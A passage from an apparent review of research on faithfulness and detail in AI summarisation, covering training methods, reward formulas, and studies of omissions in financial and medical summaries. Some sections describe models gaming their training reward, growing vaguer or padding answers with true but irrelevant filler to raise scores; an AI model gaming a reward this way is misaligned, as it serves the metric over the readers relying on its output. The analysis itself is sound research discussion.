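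In a manual check of 100 headlines from each system, the number with fabricated facts fell from 27 to 6, and the number of faithful ones rose from 68 to 87. The rest were too incomplete to judge. ROUGE-1 also rose, from 34.2 to 37.3, so the headlines were closer to the references. Cao and colleagues describe informativeness as "somewhat damaged", but only for sentences with several long facts, where FTSum sometimes used just one. For example, it reported that the space shuttle Atlantis had separated from the Mir space station but omitted the three days of tests beforehand, which the reference headline mentioned.

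On average, then, FTSum seems to have improved both faithfulness and content. But the experiment provides no evidence about wrong numbers, because the researchers had replaced every digit in the data with "#". A headline with the wrong number of days would have looked the same as one with the right number.

### Control codes

A control code is a label that a developer attaches to each training example. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, used these codes to mark how much of each example was hallucinated. A reference that gave the pool's opening year would get a code for a high level, and one that kept to the story would get a low one. The model learns to associate each code with a kind of text, so the developer can request the lowest level when generating summaries. This method keeps every training example and doesn't change the model's design.

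The test used WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies written from tables of facts. Human raters found that greater faithfulness did not reduce coverage. Summarising an article is harder in one respect, because the facts in a table have already been selected. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) applies control codes to summarisation, basing them on how many of the names and other entities in a reference summary also appear in the source.

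Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested a simple form of control on XSum. They labelled each reference summary with a code showing whether entailment software classified it as supported by the article. When a T5 model was given the "supported" code, the share of its summaries that passed the same software's check rose from 63.9% to 71.6%. ROUGE-1 barely changed, and the average length fell from 21.7 tokens to 20.9. A separate question-answering metric rose by only two points, so part of the gain may be specific to the software that assigned the codes.

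Codes like these could also encourage vagueness. A reference with no date can't have an unsupported date, so general references are more likely to get the "supported" code. The small drop in length fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

### Removing unsupported text from training

A developer can discard unsupported references instead of labelling them. Roit and colleagues removed every XSum reference that failed the entailment test, which left 60% of the training set. People judged 31% of the summaries from a model trained on this smaller set fully supported, compared with 27% after ordinary training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

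Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, looked for a more precise way to find bad examples than Loss Truncation, because most of a summary's loss comes from ordinary words. Their version adds up only the loss on names, dates, numbers and other entities, and skips the summary if that total is high. They also tried deleting any reference sentence that contained an entity missing from the source. The table shows the share of BART's summaries with at least one such entity, along with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. Cochrane is a collection of medical reviews with summaries written by experts.

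| Training method | Cochrane: unsupported entity | ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail: unsupported entity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 44.7 | 68.1% | 29.9 |
| Skip summaries with high loss | 42.7% | 37.6 | 58.8% | 29.0 |
| Skip summaries with high entity loss | 20.6% | 21.8 | 61.3% | 29.7 |
| Delete unsupported sentences | 42.1% | 33.7 | 32.0% | 34.5 |

On Cochrane, the entity-based method removed the most errors, but it also halved ROUGE-L. QuestEval, which partly checks whether a summary covers the source, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, so the summaries had probably lost useful content as well as errors. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting unsupported sentences roughly halved the share of summaries with an unsupported entity and raised ROUGE-L. No method worked well on XSum, where that share never fell below 69%. Its reference summaries are single sentences, so deleting an unsupported one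 leaves nothing to train on.

One Cochrane example shows the difference between a harmless omission and one that loses useful information. Many of the reference summaries say how recent the evidence is, even though the source does not give the date. Models trained on them learned to invent dates, and one summary gave both May 2017 and March 2017. Both forms of loss truncation avoided this. The entity-based version also kept the fact that the review's only trial had data from 34 women, while the ordinary version left it out.

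Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, worked at the level of single words. Their method, MUFASSA, estimates how much each word of a summary depends on the source:

*m*(*y*ₜ) = P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) − P′(*y*ₜ | *x*′, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*′ is a damaged copy of the source, and P′ comes from a model trained on damaged copies. All entities in the copy are masked when scoring names and other entities, and its words are shuffled when scoring verbs and adjectives. If a word is just as likely without the relevant information, the source probably does not support it. One article gave only the surname of the politician Kezia Dugdale. In its summary, "Kezia" had a probability of 0.924 with the original and 0.949 with the masked copy, so its score was slightly negative.

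During training, the software deletes low-scoring words from the reference summary. For example, "A 90-year-old man has been reunited with the car he won" becomes "A man has been reunited with the car he won". Goyal and colleagues' method ignored the loss on a doubtful word but left the word in place, so the model still learned to continue from it.

Three people rated each system's summaries of 80 XSum articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with ordinary BART, MUFASSA's deletion of unsupported words from the training data raised faithfulness from 3.32 to 3.59 and coverage from 3.22 to 3.35. Only the faithfulness gain was statistically significant, and coherence fell from 5.00 to 4.92. The deletion did not make the summaries less informative overall, but the raters judged coverage as a whole, and no one counted dates and numbers separately.

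### Rewarding faithfulness

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output: the model writes a summary, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward that Roit and colleagues used has two parts:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log(P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_old(*y* | *x*))

P(entailment) is the estimated probability that the source entails the whole summary. The second part penalises summaries that the model now writes more often than it did before this training, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards safe but useless text.

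The formula shows why such a reward encourages omission. Suppose the software gives "The pool will shut on 30 June" an entailment probability of 0.90 and "The pool will shut" 0.99. Both are true, but the shorter sentence earns more. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the vague sentence relative to the detailed one by

(0.99 / 0.90)^((1 − α) / α)

This is 1.1⁴, or about 1.5, with α = 0.2, and 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, with α = 0.1. A weaker penalty therefore turns a small difference in the entailment score into a much stronger preference for vagueness.

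The XSum results fit this pattern. The table shows the average length in tokens and the percentage of positive human ratings for 100 summaries from each model, with three raters per summary. The two rewarded models also differed in how randomly they sampled words.

| Training | Length | Supported by the source | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.7 | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 20.1 | 39% | 71% | 45% |
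| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 17.7 | 57% | 78% | 61% |

Summaries from the model with the weaker penalty were supported by the source twice as often as the ordinary model's, and were 18% shorter. Raters also found their content more salient, so the summaries kept their main points, though a summary can do that and still omit a date.

The researchers examined 60 summaries whose entailment label flipped during training with α = 0.2, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". Other changes replaced a claim or a participant, and some summaries changed in more than one way. One new summary left out the arrest of two people on suspicion of manslaughter and changed the age of the boy who had died from three to four, so at least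 one of those ages was wrong.

Model size mattered too. The models in the table had 11 billion parameters. A version with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, which raised its entailment score without making it a better summariser.

The reward also missed many errors, so training could not remove them. With α = 0.1, the software classified 95% of summaries as supported, but people accepted only 57%. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had small additions, mostly names, numbers, places and job titles. One correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article did not mention his job.

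*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines two metrics to try to make the training signal more reliable. A model writes two similar summaries of each source. One metric measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to sentences in the source, and the other, SummaC, measures entailment. If both metrics score the same summary higher, the pair becomes a training example, and the model learns to make that summary more likely. The researchers discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed.

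BART's average AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve, with Llama 3.2 3B rising from 86.1 to 88.7. Neither training metric penalises omissions, so agreement between them does not prevent them.

GPT-4o-mini then compared the new summaries with those from before the preference training. It chose the older ones in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, often because they had more detail, even though its instructions described a good summary as "not overly specific". Ye and colleagues say their method reduced the risk of hallucination by "generating fewer details". They consider some of the lost details unnecessary but did not measure how many were.

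### Rewarding detail as well

A reward can discourage omission by counting correct claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does this for long answers to open questions, where the model has no source to summarise. Its reward has three terms:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that evidence supports. *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before.

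In the earlier worked example, this reward would favour the detailed summary. On average, 6.78 of its seven claims are right, so its first term is 6.78 / 8, or 0.85. Without the quantities, the first term is 3.96 / 5, or 0.79. The detailed summary scores higher on the first term alone because adding 1 to *T* penalises short answers more than long ones. But if two of the three quantities were wrong and everything else was right, the first term would be 0.63 for the detailed summary and 0.80 for the vague one. Leaving aside the third term, the detailed summary would then score higher overall only if λ was above about 0.96.

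The original study reported gains in both precision and detail. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a tenth of the original steps and found a gain only in precision. In biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On other factual questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, while supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The training was too short to refute the original result. The settings released with the method also set λ to zero, which switches off the explicit reward for detail.

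Amatya and colleagues also found that a model can raise its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In a separate comparison on a common model, 36% of the biographies from this method contained such filler. A summariser trained the same way could fill its summaries with correct but trivial details. One remedy would be to count only facts from a list of important ones, which would turn the second term into a reward for coverage, but someone would have to produce that list for each source.

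### Planning what to include

A summariser can also select details before it writes any sentences. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to write a list of entities first and then a summary based on the list. For the pool story, the plan might be "Tarnley, Mill Lane, 1974". Software can then remove "1974", which isn't in the story, and the model writes the summary from "Tarnley, Mill Lane".

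Removing unsupported entities from the plan deletes them before the model has built a sentence around them, which avoids the awkward gaps that later editing can leave. Narayan and colleagues also report that planning made the entities in summaries more specific on all four of their datasets. However, this method still deletes information, and a plan that lists "14 March" does not specify whether it is the date of the vote or the closure.

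LOOMSUM, the system that Zhou and colleagues built for financial reports, plans with whole claims instead of single entities. It aims to prevent summaries that combine a correct figure with a correct explanation of something else. GPT-5-nano carries out the steps without further training:

1. It extracts single claims from the text and tables, and records where each came from.
2. It links each figure to any passage that explains, compares or qualifies it.
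3. It merges claims that repeat each other, but keeps conflicting values and different reporting periods separate.
4. It arranges the claims in a plan and writes the summary, using similar reports and their summaries as examples.

In the report with the $10.8 million recovery of credit loss provisions, LOOMSUM's summary stated that the recovery had raised net interest income from $51.4 million to $62.2 million. A system given the whole report at once included the $10.8 million figure but attributed it to better loan performance and did not connect it to the rise in income.

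Zhou and colleagues rate a claim's figure, its explanation and the link between them, and use the lowest rating as the claim's faithfulness score. If the figure and explanation each score 1 but the link scores 0.25, the claim gets 0.25. Their coverage score credits a claim in the reference only if the summary includes it and the source supports the summary's version. The table compares four systems on English reports about company results and on USTT, a set of shorter Chinese financial texts, with length in tokens.

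| System | English: faithfulness | Coverage | Length | Chinese: faithfulness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank (copies sentences) | 63.2 | 12.3 | 280 | 66.4 | 19.1 | 112 |
| Whole report at once | 68.2 | 14.7 | 251 | 58.5 | 18.4 | 176 |
| Retrieved passages only | 69.5 | 13.1 | 243 | 60.6 | 15.3 | 154 |
| LOOMSUM | 71.4 | 17.8 | 562 | 63.7 | 19.8 | 137 |

LOOMSUM beat the other two GPT-5-nano systems on both measures. Its summaries of the English reports were more than twice as long as theirs, which probably explains some of the extra coverage. The Chinese results are better evidence because LOOMSUM's summaries were the shortest of the three. It also included more of the reference's numbers (49.8% numerical coverage, compared with 30.4% for the next-best system). But TextRank, which only copies sentences, was more faithful on the Chinese texts and nearly matched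 LOOMSUM's overall coverage.

Some of LOOMSUM's advantage came from the example summaries in the last step. Its lead in faithfulness on the English results reports shrank to one point when the system that used retrieved passages got the same examples. LOOMSUM still seems to improve both faithfulness and coverage, but not by much. Every system's coverage score was below 20 out of 100.

### Choosing and editing finished summaries

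A developer who can't retrain a model can choose among its candidate summaries, as HERMAN does with quantities. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, choose by the share of a summary's entities, including quantities, that the source does not contain:

risk = (1 − entities found in the source / all entities in the summary) × 100

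A summary with four entities, three of them from the source, has a risk of 25. The software keeps the candidates with the lowest risk and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

To test the idea, annotators examined 290 entities from BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. About 90% of the entities that appeared in the source were used in the right context. Of those missing from the source, 71% were hallucinations, and most of the rest were reasonable inferences, such as "USA" from "New York". The risk score is therefore a useful warning, but it does not detect the roughly 10% of source entities that are used in the wrong context.

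On XSum, choosing the least risky summary from a larger set of candidates reduced the share of summaries with an entity from outside the source to 21%, from 52% with ordinary beam search. ROUGE-1 also fell, from 45.3 to 40.2, but nearly all of that drop came from changing the set of candidates, not from choosing the least risky one. The most probable summaries from the same set scored 40.3, and 61% of them had an outside entity.

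The effect on detail is uncertain because Akani and colleagues did not report how many entities the chosen summaries kept. The risk score is also undefined for a summary with no entities, so software that treats an undefined score as zero risk can choose the vaguest candidate. In a human check of only ten XSum articles, the share of entities used correctly rose from 49% to 62%.

Choosing among candidate summaries can make the output more faithful and more informative if at least one candidate is both correct and detailed. Ladhak and colleagues' selector had such candidates for most headlines but often failed to identify them. If every candidate gives the wrong date, the error will remain unless the software edits the summary.

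*Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (2022) trains an editor to delete unsupported entities. Software inserts one, two or three extra entities into a reference summary, and the editor learns to restore the original. If a source gives a pool's closing date but not its opening year, such an editor should shorten "The Mill Lane pool, which opened in 1974, will shut on 30 June" to "The Mill Lane pool will shut on 30 June". Training the editor on data with heavier cuts lowered either ROUGE or the share of entities that the source supported.

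A deletion editor suits extrinsic errors because the source has no correct value to insert. It is less useful for the 14 March error, where it could remove the date but not replace it with 30 June. The same study compares its editor with ReDRESS, which rewrites summaries and can insert related entities. This can preserve more detail, but an inserted entity may also be wrong. The study ranks the rewrites by how many of their entities occur in the source, which would not catch the 14 March error because that date does occur there.

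### Which methods improve both measures?

FTSum has the clearest gains in both faithfulness and informativeness, although it only generated headlines and its test excluded wrong numbers. MUFASSA's word deletion made summaries more faithful without lowering their coverage ratings. LOOMSUM has the most direct evidence on numbers, since it measured numerical coverage as well as faithfulness. Deleting unsupported sentences from the CNN/DailyMail references also looks promising, but only on automatic measures.

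The preference training by Ye and colleagues mostly reduced both errors and detail, as did Flores and Cohan's entity-based training on Cochrane. The entailment reward had mixed results, since readers found the main content more salient but the model dropped times and places. The evidence for entity plans, selection by entity risk and deletion editors lacks a count of the correct details that remain.

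The more promising methods either give the model better access to supported facts or remove material that the source never contained. The software should therefore check a doubtful figure against the source before changing it. It should insert the right value if the source has it, generalise if the source supports only a broader statement, and delete the claim if the source supports neither.

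## What does a missing detail cost the reader?

A summary can lead its reader to a different decision even if it contains nothing false. In a 2026 test on company filings, plain summaries changed an AI model's investment judgement in 31.5% of cases, partly because they dropped the facts that qualified the headline results. Summaries of medical research often leave out the limits of a finding. In two clinical studies, an omission was less likely to be serious than a false statement, but omissions were so common that they made up most of the serious errors. Many omissions are harmless, though, and a summary has to leave things out to be useful. Most of the evidence comes from AI decision-makers or from experts' ratings of possible harm, not from people who acted on a summary.

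### Investment decisions

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary leads to the same investment decision as its source. The sources were 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors, and management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings. All the companies were in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. A language model reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length.

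Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. Given either the source or the summary, each estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or anything in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary and the source lead to different decisions:

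flip rate = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ 1[decision from summary *i* ≠ decision from source *i*]

Here *N* is the number of documents, and the bracketed term is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the source gives probabilities of 0.2 for bear, 0.5 for neutral and 0.3 for bull, and the summary gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The decision flips from neutral to bull. With a summary that gave 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, the decision would stay neutral, so no flip would be counted even though the outlook is also more optimistic than in the source. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is 0.20 for the first summary and 0.15 for the second.

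Some flips would occur without any summary, because the decision models did not always give the same answer twice. The first row of the table shows how often a second reading of the source changed the decision.

| Text given to the decision model | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt asking for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
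| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Better supported of two summaries with qualifiers | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Source with low-information words deleted | 43.0% | 40.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the plain summaries in the table. Summaries from three other models also had flip rates more than twice the baseline. In a smaller test on 150 documents, the flip rate stayed well above the baseline even when summaries were allowed 40 bullet points instead of 20.

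To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a language model split each filing into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as "sales rose 8%". Context facts affect how to interpret a headline, such as "most of the rise came from one order that will not recur". The rest are boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries.

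The researchers then added the missing context facts to the end of the summaries that had flipped a decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of cases for filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the choice of facts accounts for about 20 percentage points of the recovery. For earnings calls the gap was narrower, at 33% compared with 19% to 27%. Part of the advantage is built into the test, because the instructions defined a context fact as one whose removal would change how the decision model interpreted a headline.

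The qualifier prompt asked the summariser to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each point its meaning, and to explain what each figure it included implied. On filings, this prompt cut the flip rate by about a third without making the summaries noticeably longer. On earnings calls, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The two prompts differed in other ways too. The second included an instruction to preserve the bear, neutral or bull judgement that another model would make from the bullet points. The plain prompt required exactly one fact per bullet point, which tends to separate a figure from its qualifier. An ordinary summary in full sentences might therefore produce a flip rate below 31.5%.

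Summaries can still omit qualifiers when the prompt asks for them. On an earnings call, the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A second summary kept both qualifications. The decision model's output was neutral when it was given the source or the second summary, but bullish when it was given the first.

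A flip, or change of decision, does not necessarily leave the reader worse off, because the decision based on the source may itself be wrong. The decision models also had instructions to ignore everything but the text, whereas a human investor would know the share price and something about the company. Lee and colleagues describe the summaries as factually plausible but do not report how many of the summaries' statements the source supported, so some of the flips may come from errors instead of omissions.

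### Scientific findings

The conclusions of a research paper usually have limits, such as who took part, what dose they received and how long the study lasted. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, of which 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

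Two specialists classified the conclusions of every source and summary as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense, as if it applied beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action

By this standard, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows the percentage of their summaries that had one, for each of three prompts.

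| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstract summaries, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies but did not mention doses, time limits or the people studied. Lee and colleagues' prompt, which reduced flips, listed the kinds of detail to keep. This difference could explain why only their prompt helped, although the two studies used different models and measures.

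One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out both doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor who read only the summary could not tell that the result covered just six months of treatment. The conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote does not mention safety, so the summary may also have added that claim.

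Other changes in the count matter much less. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee *did not* result in significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat, and a summary wrote that it *does not* significantly increase these heartbeats. The change of tense alone makes this count as a generalised conclusion, though few readers would act differently because of it. The percentages in the table are therefore higher than the share of summaries that would mislead someone, though Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this on readers.

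Short summaries can keep the limits a study places on its conclusions. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might do worse than the experts.

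They also conclude that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones. The results for the medical abstracts are less clear. With a plain request, the rate rose from 51% for Llama 2 to 89% for Llama 3.3, but ChatGPT-4.5 (41%) and DeepSeek (46%) had lower rates than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50%).

All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from a related task, in which researchers ask a model whether anyone has studied a particular question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied when asked for a direct judgement, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The answers also overstated what related papers had established. The models recognised most of these overstatements when they checked the full papers separately,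 so the main problem was not a lack of ability.

### Medical notes

Clinical studies often count both omissions and hallucinations. The largest set of ratings comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 turned 25 transcripts of doctors' consultations into clinical notes. Two doctors reviewed each note and marked every sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

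The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Because the denominators differ, errors per note are easier to compare. The 450 notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial products that write notes from recordings of consultations. Actors played the doctor and patient in eight scenarios, and four doctors rated the severity of every error from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 meant that the error could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment. The counts for the scribes in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a total of 204 errors.

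| | Errors | Serious errors | Share that were serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 notes: hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-4 notes: omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |
| Seven scribes: false statements | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Seven scribes: omissions | 171 | 9 | 5% |

In both studies, a false statement was about three times as likely to be serious as an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the serious errors in the GPT-4 notes and 60% of those in the scribes' notes. The 60% is based on only 15 serious errors. The scribes' omissions included family history, smoking habits and medication details.

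Doctors who use such tools also notice omissions more often than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries of patient records. Forty-six comments concerned missing information and five concerned hallucinations. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Some other information was missing because the tool never received the relevant notes. It used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could process only 8,192 tokens at a time. Newer models can process far more text.

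epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians in a hospital pilot published in May 2026 used AI-generated text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. It names missing details as the main remaining concern.

Other evidence is less reassuring about the statements that do appear. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, at a group of seven hospitals. The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Software also flagged 11.8% of the facts in 671 summaries as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary. The software had agreed with physicians on 97% of facts in a final check, but that check covered only five summaries.

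Medical records contain a lot of repetition, so using 5.8% of the notes is not necessarily a fault. But a fact that appears only in the unused notes will be missing from the summary, and a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell whether such a fact exists.

### Leaving things out is the purpose of a summary

Most omissions can reasonably be treated as legitimate. Asgari and colleagues note that a useful summary must remove some information, and that the right amount depends on the context and the reader. The doctors in their study rated 83% of the omissions as minor. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covered 100 hospital visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

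Some readers prefer a less complete text. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred reports simplified by an AI model to those simplified by professionals, although both expert reviewers considered the professionals' versions more complete. People can also remember more from summaries than from full texts, according to earlier evidence cited in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025).

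Reviewers don't always prefer the more complete of two notes. A study of 100 hospital stays, described in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, compared accounts of each stay by language models and physicians. The models' accounts had more omissions and inaccuracies, but reviewers rated the overall quality of both kinds similarly. This suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant, though an overall rating can hide a serious one.

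The best evidence for this view comes from Lee and colleagues' own study. They tested summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, and measured how well its predictions matched the ranking of actual returns in the next quarter. Summaries chosen by checking two candidates against the source had over 90% fewer tokens than the original documents. Forecasts based on these summaries still scored 8.3% higher than those based on the full text, evidently because the full text contained material that made the forecasts worse.

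The same test shows that what a summary omits matters. Forecasts from the checked summaries scored 23.8% higher than those from plain summaries, which puts forecasts from the plain summaries about 13% below those from the full documents. The size of both effects is uncertain because the researchers give only relative changes, for about 100 companies over three quarters.

An omission is therefore easiest to defend if the reader would make the same decision with the full source, which depends on who is reading. Someone who wants to know whether the Mill Lane pool will survive doesn't need the closing date, but a parent who has paid for swimming lessons in July does. A general-purpose summariser has no information about which of them will read its output. Kahl and colleagues suspect that this lack of information contributed to the omissions in their study, because the tool used one prompt for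 both emergency doctors and primary care doctors, who need different information.

### A wrong dose and a missing dose

A second defence of omission is that a false detail does more harm than a missing one. A doctor may prescribe a wrong dose given in a note, but will probably look up a missing one. The ratings support this for single errors, since false statements were rated serious more often than omissions in both clinical studies.

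However, a summariser that deletes a doubtful detail does not know whether it is wrong. Suppose that the detail has a probability *p* of being wrong, that a wrong detail does harm *w*, and that a missing one does harm *m*. Keeping it causes an expected harm of *p* × *w*. Deleting it causes harm *m* in every case, because the reader lacks the correct detail whether or not the draft had it right. Deletion is better only if

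*p* > *m* / *w*

If harm is proportional to the share of errors that doctors considered serious, the threshold is 0.17 / 0.44, or 38%, for the GPT-4 notes and about 29% for the scribes. A detail with a 6% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier worked example, would be far below both thresholds, so the summariser should keep it.

These thresholds are rough because the doctors rated all kinds of error together, even though a missing dose differs from a missing smoking habit. Deleting a detail with a 6% risk of being wrong is justified only if a wrong detail is about 17 times as harmful as a missing one. That is plausible for the dose of a dangerous drug, particularly if the gap is obvious and the doctor can easily find the right figure. It is much less plausible for the length of a clinical trial, which a reader may not realise is missing.

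A more detailed prompt can reduce both omissions and hallucinations. In one comparison, Asgari and colleagues replaced a prompt that stressed accuracy in general terms with one that asked for precise wording, important negative findings and every quantity in the transcript. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. In another series of experiments, similar changes reduced major omissions from 61 to none, while total hallucinations fell from four to three.

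These results may not carry over fully to new consultations, because the researchers refined the prompts on the same small set of transcripts. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the original prompts. When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, major hallucinations rose to 25, from four with the ordinary prompt that stressed accuracy, and major omissions rose to 47, from 24.

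Length did not explain the scribes' errors either. Draper and colleagues found only weak correlations between the length of a summary and its number of errors, and neither was statistically significant.

### Whether readers check the source

The third defence is that readers who need more detail can consult the source. This works best when they can tell what is missing. Every closure has a date, so someone who reads "The pool will shut" can see that the date has been left out and search the article for "shut". But nothing in a summary of the vote would show that there was a petition against it. To find out, the reader may have to go through the whole source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

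Readers usually can't tell that a qualifier is missing. If a summary says only that a drug is effective, nothing in it shows that the trial lasted 26 weeks. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes detecting such omissions by replacing a fact in the source with a plausible alternative. This should make the summary's wording much less probable if the summary expresses the fact, and have a smaller effect if it omits the fact. Someone still has to choose which facts to test, as with a checklist.

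Doctors find some omissions, as Kahl and colleagues' 46 comments show, but those physicians were evaluating the tool and may check less in everyday work. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a tool at NYU Langone Health in New York in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI-generated ones. The researchers worried that polished writing had led the junior doctors to trust the drafts too much.

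Other readers may see little reason to look further. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews. When the two agreed, 89.3% said they had enough information, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. An omission rarely creates such a conflict, though a false statement can. However, participants were given the reviews, so the experiment did not test whether people would seek out a source.

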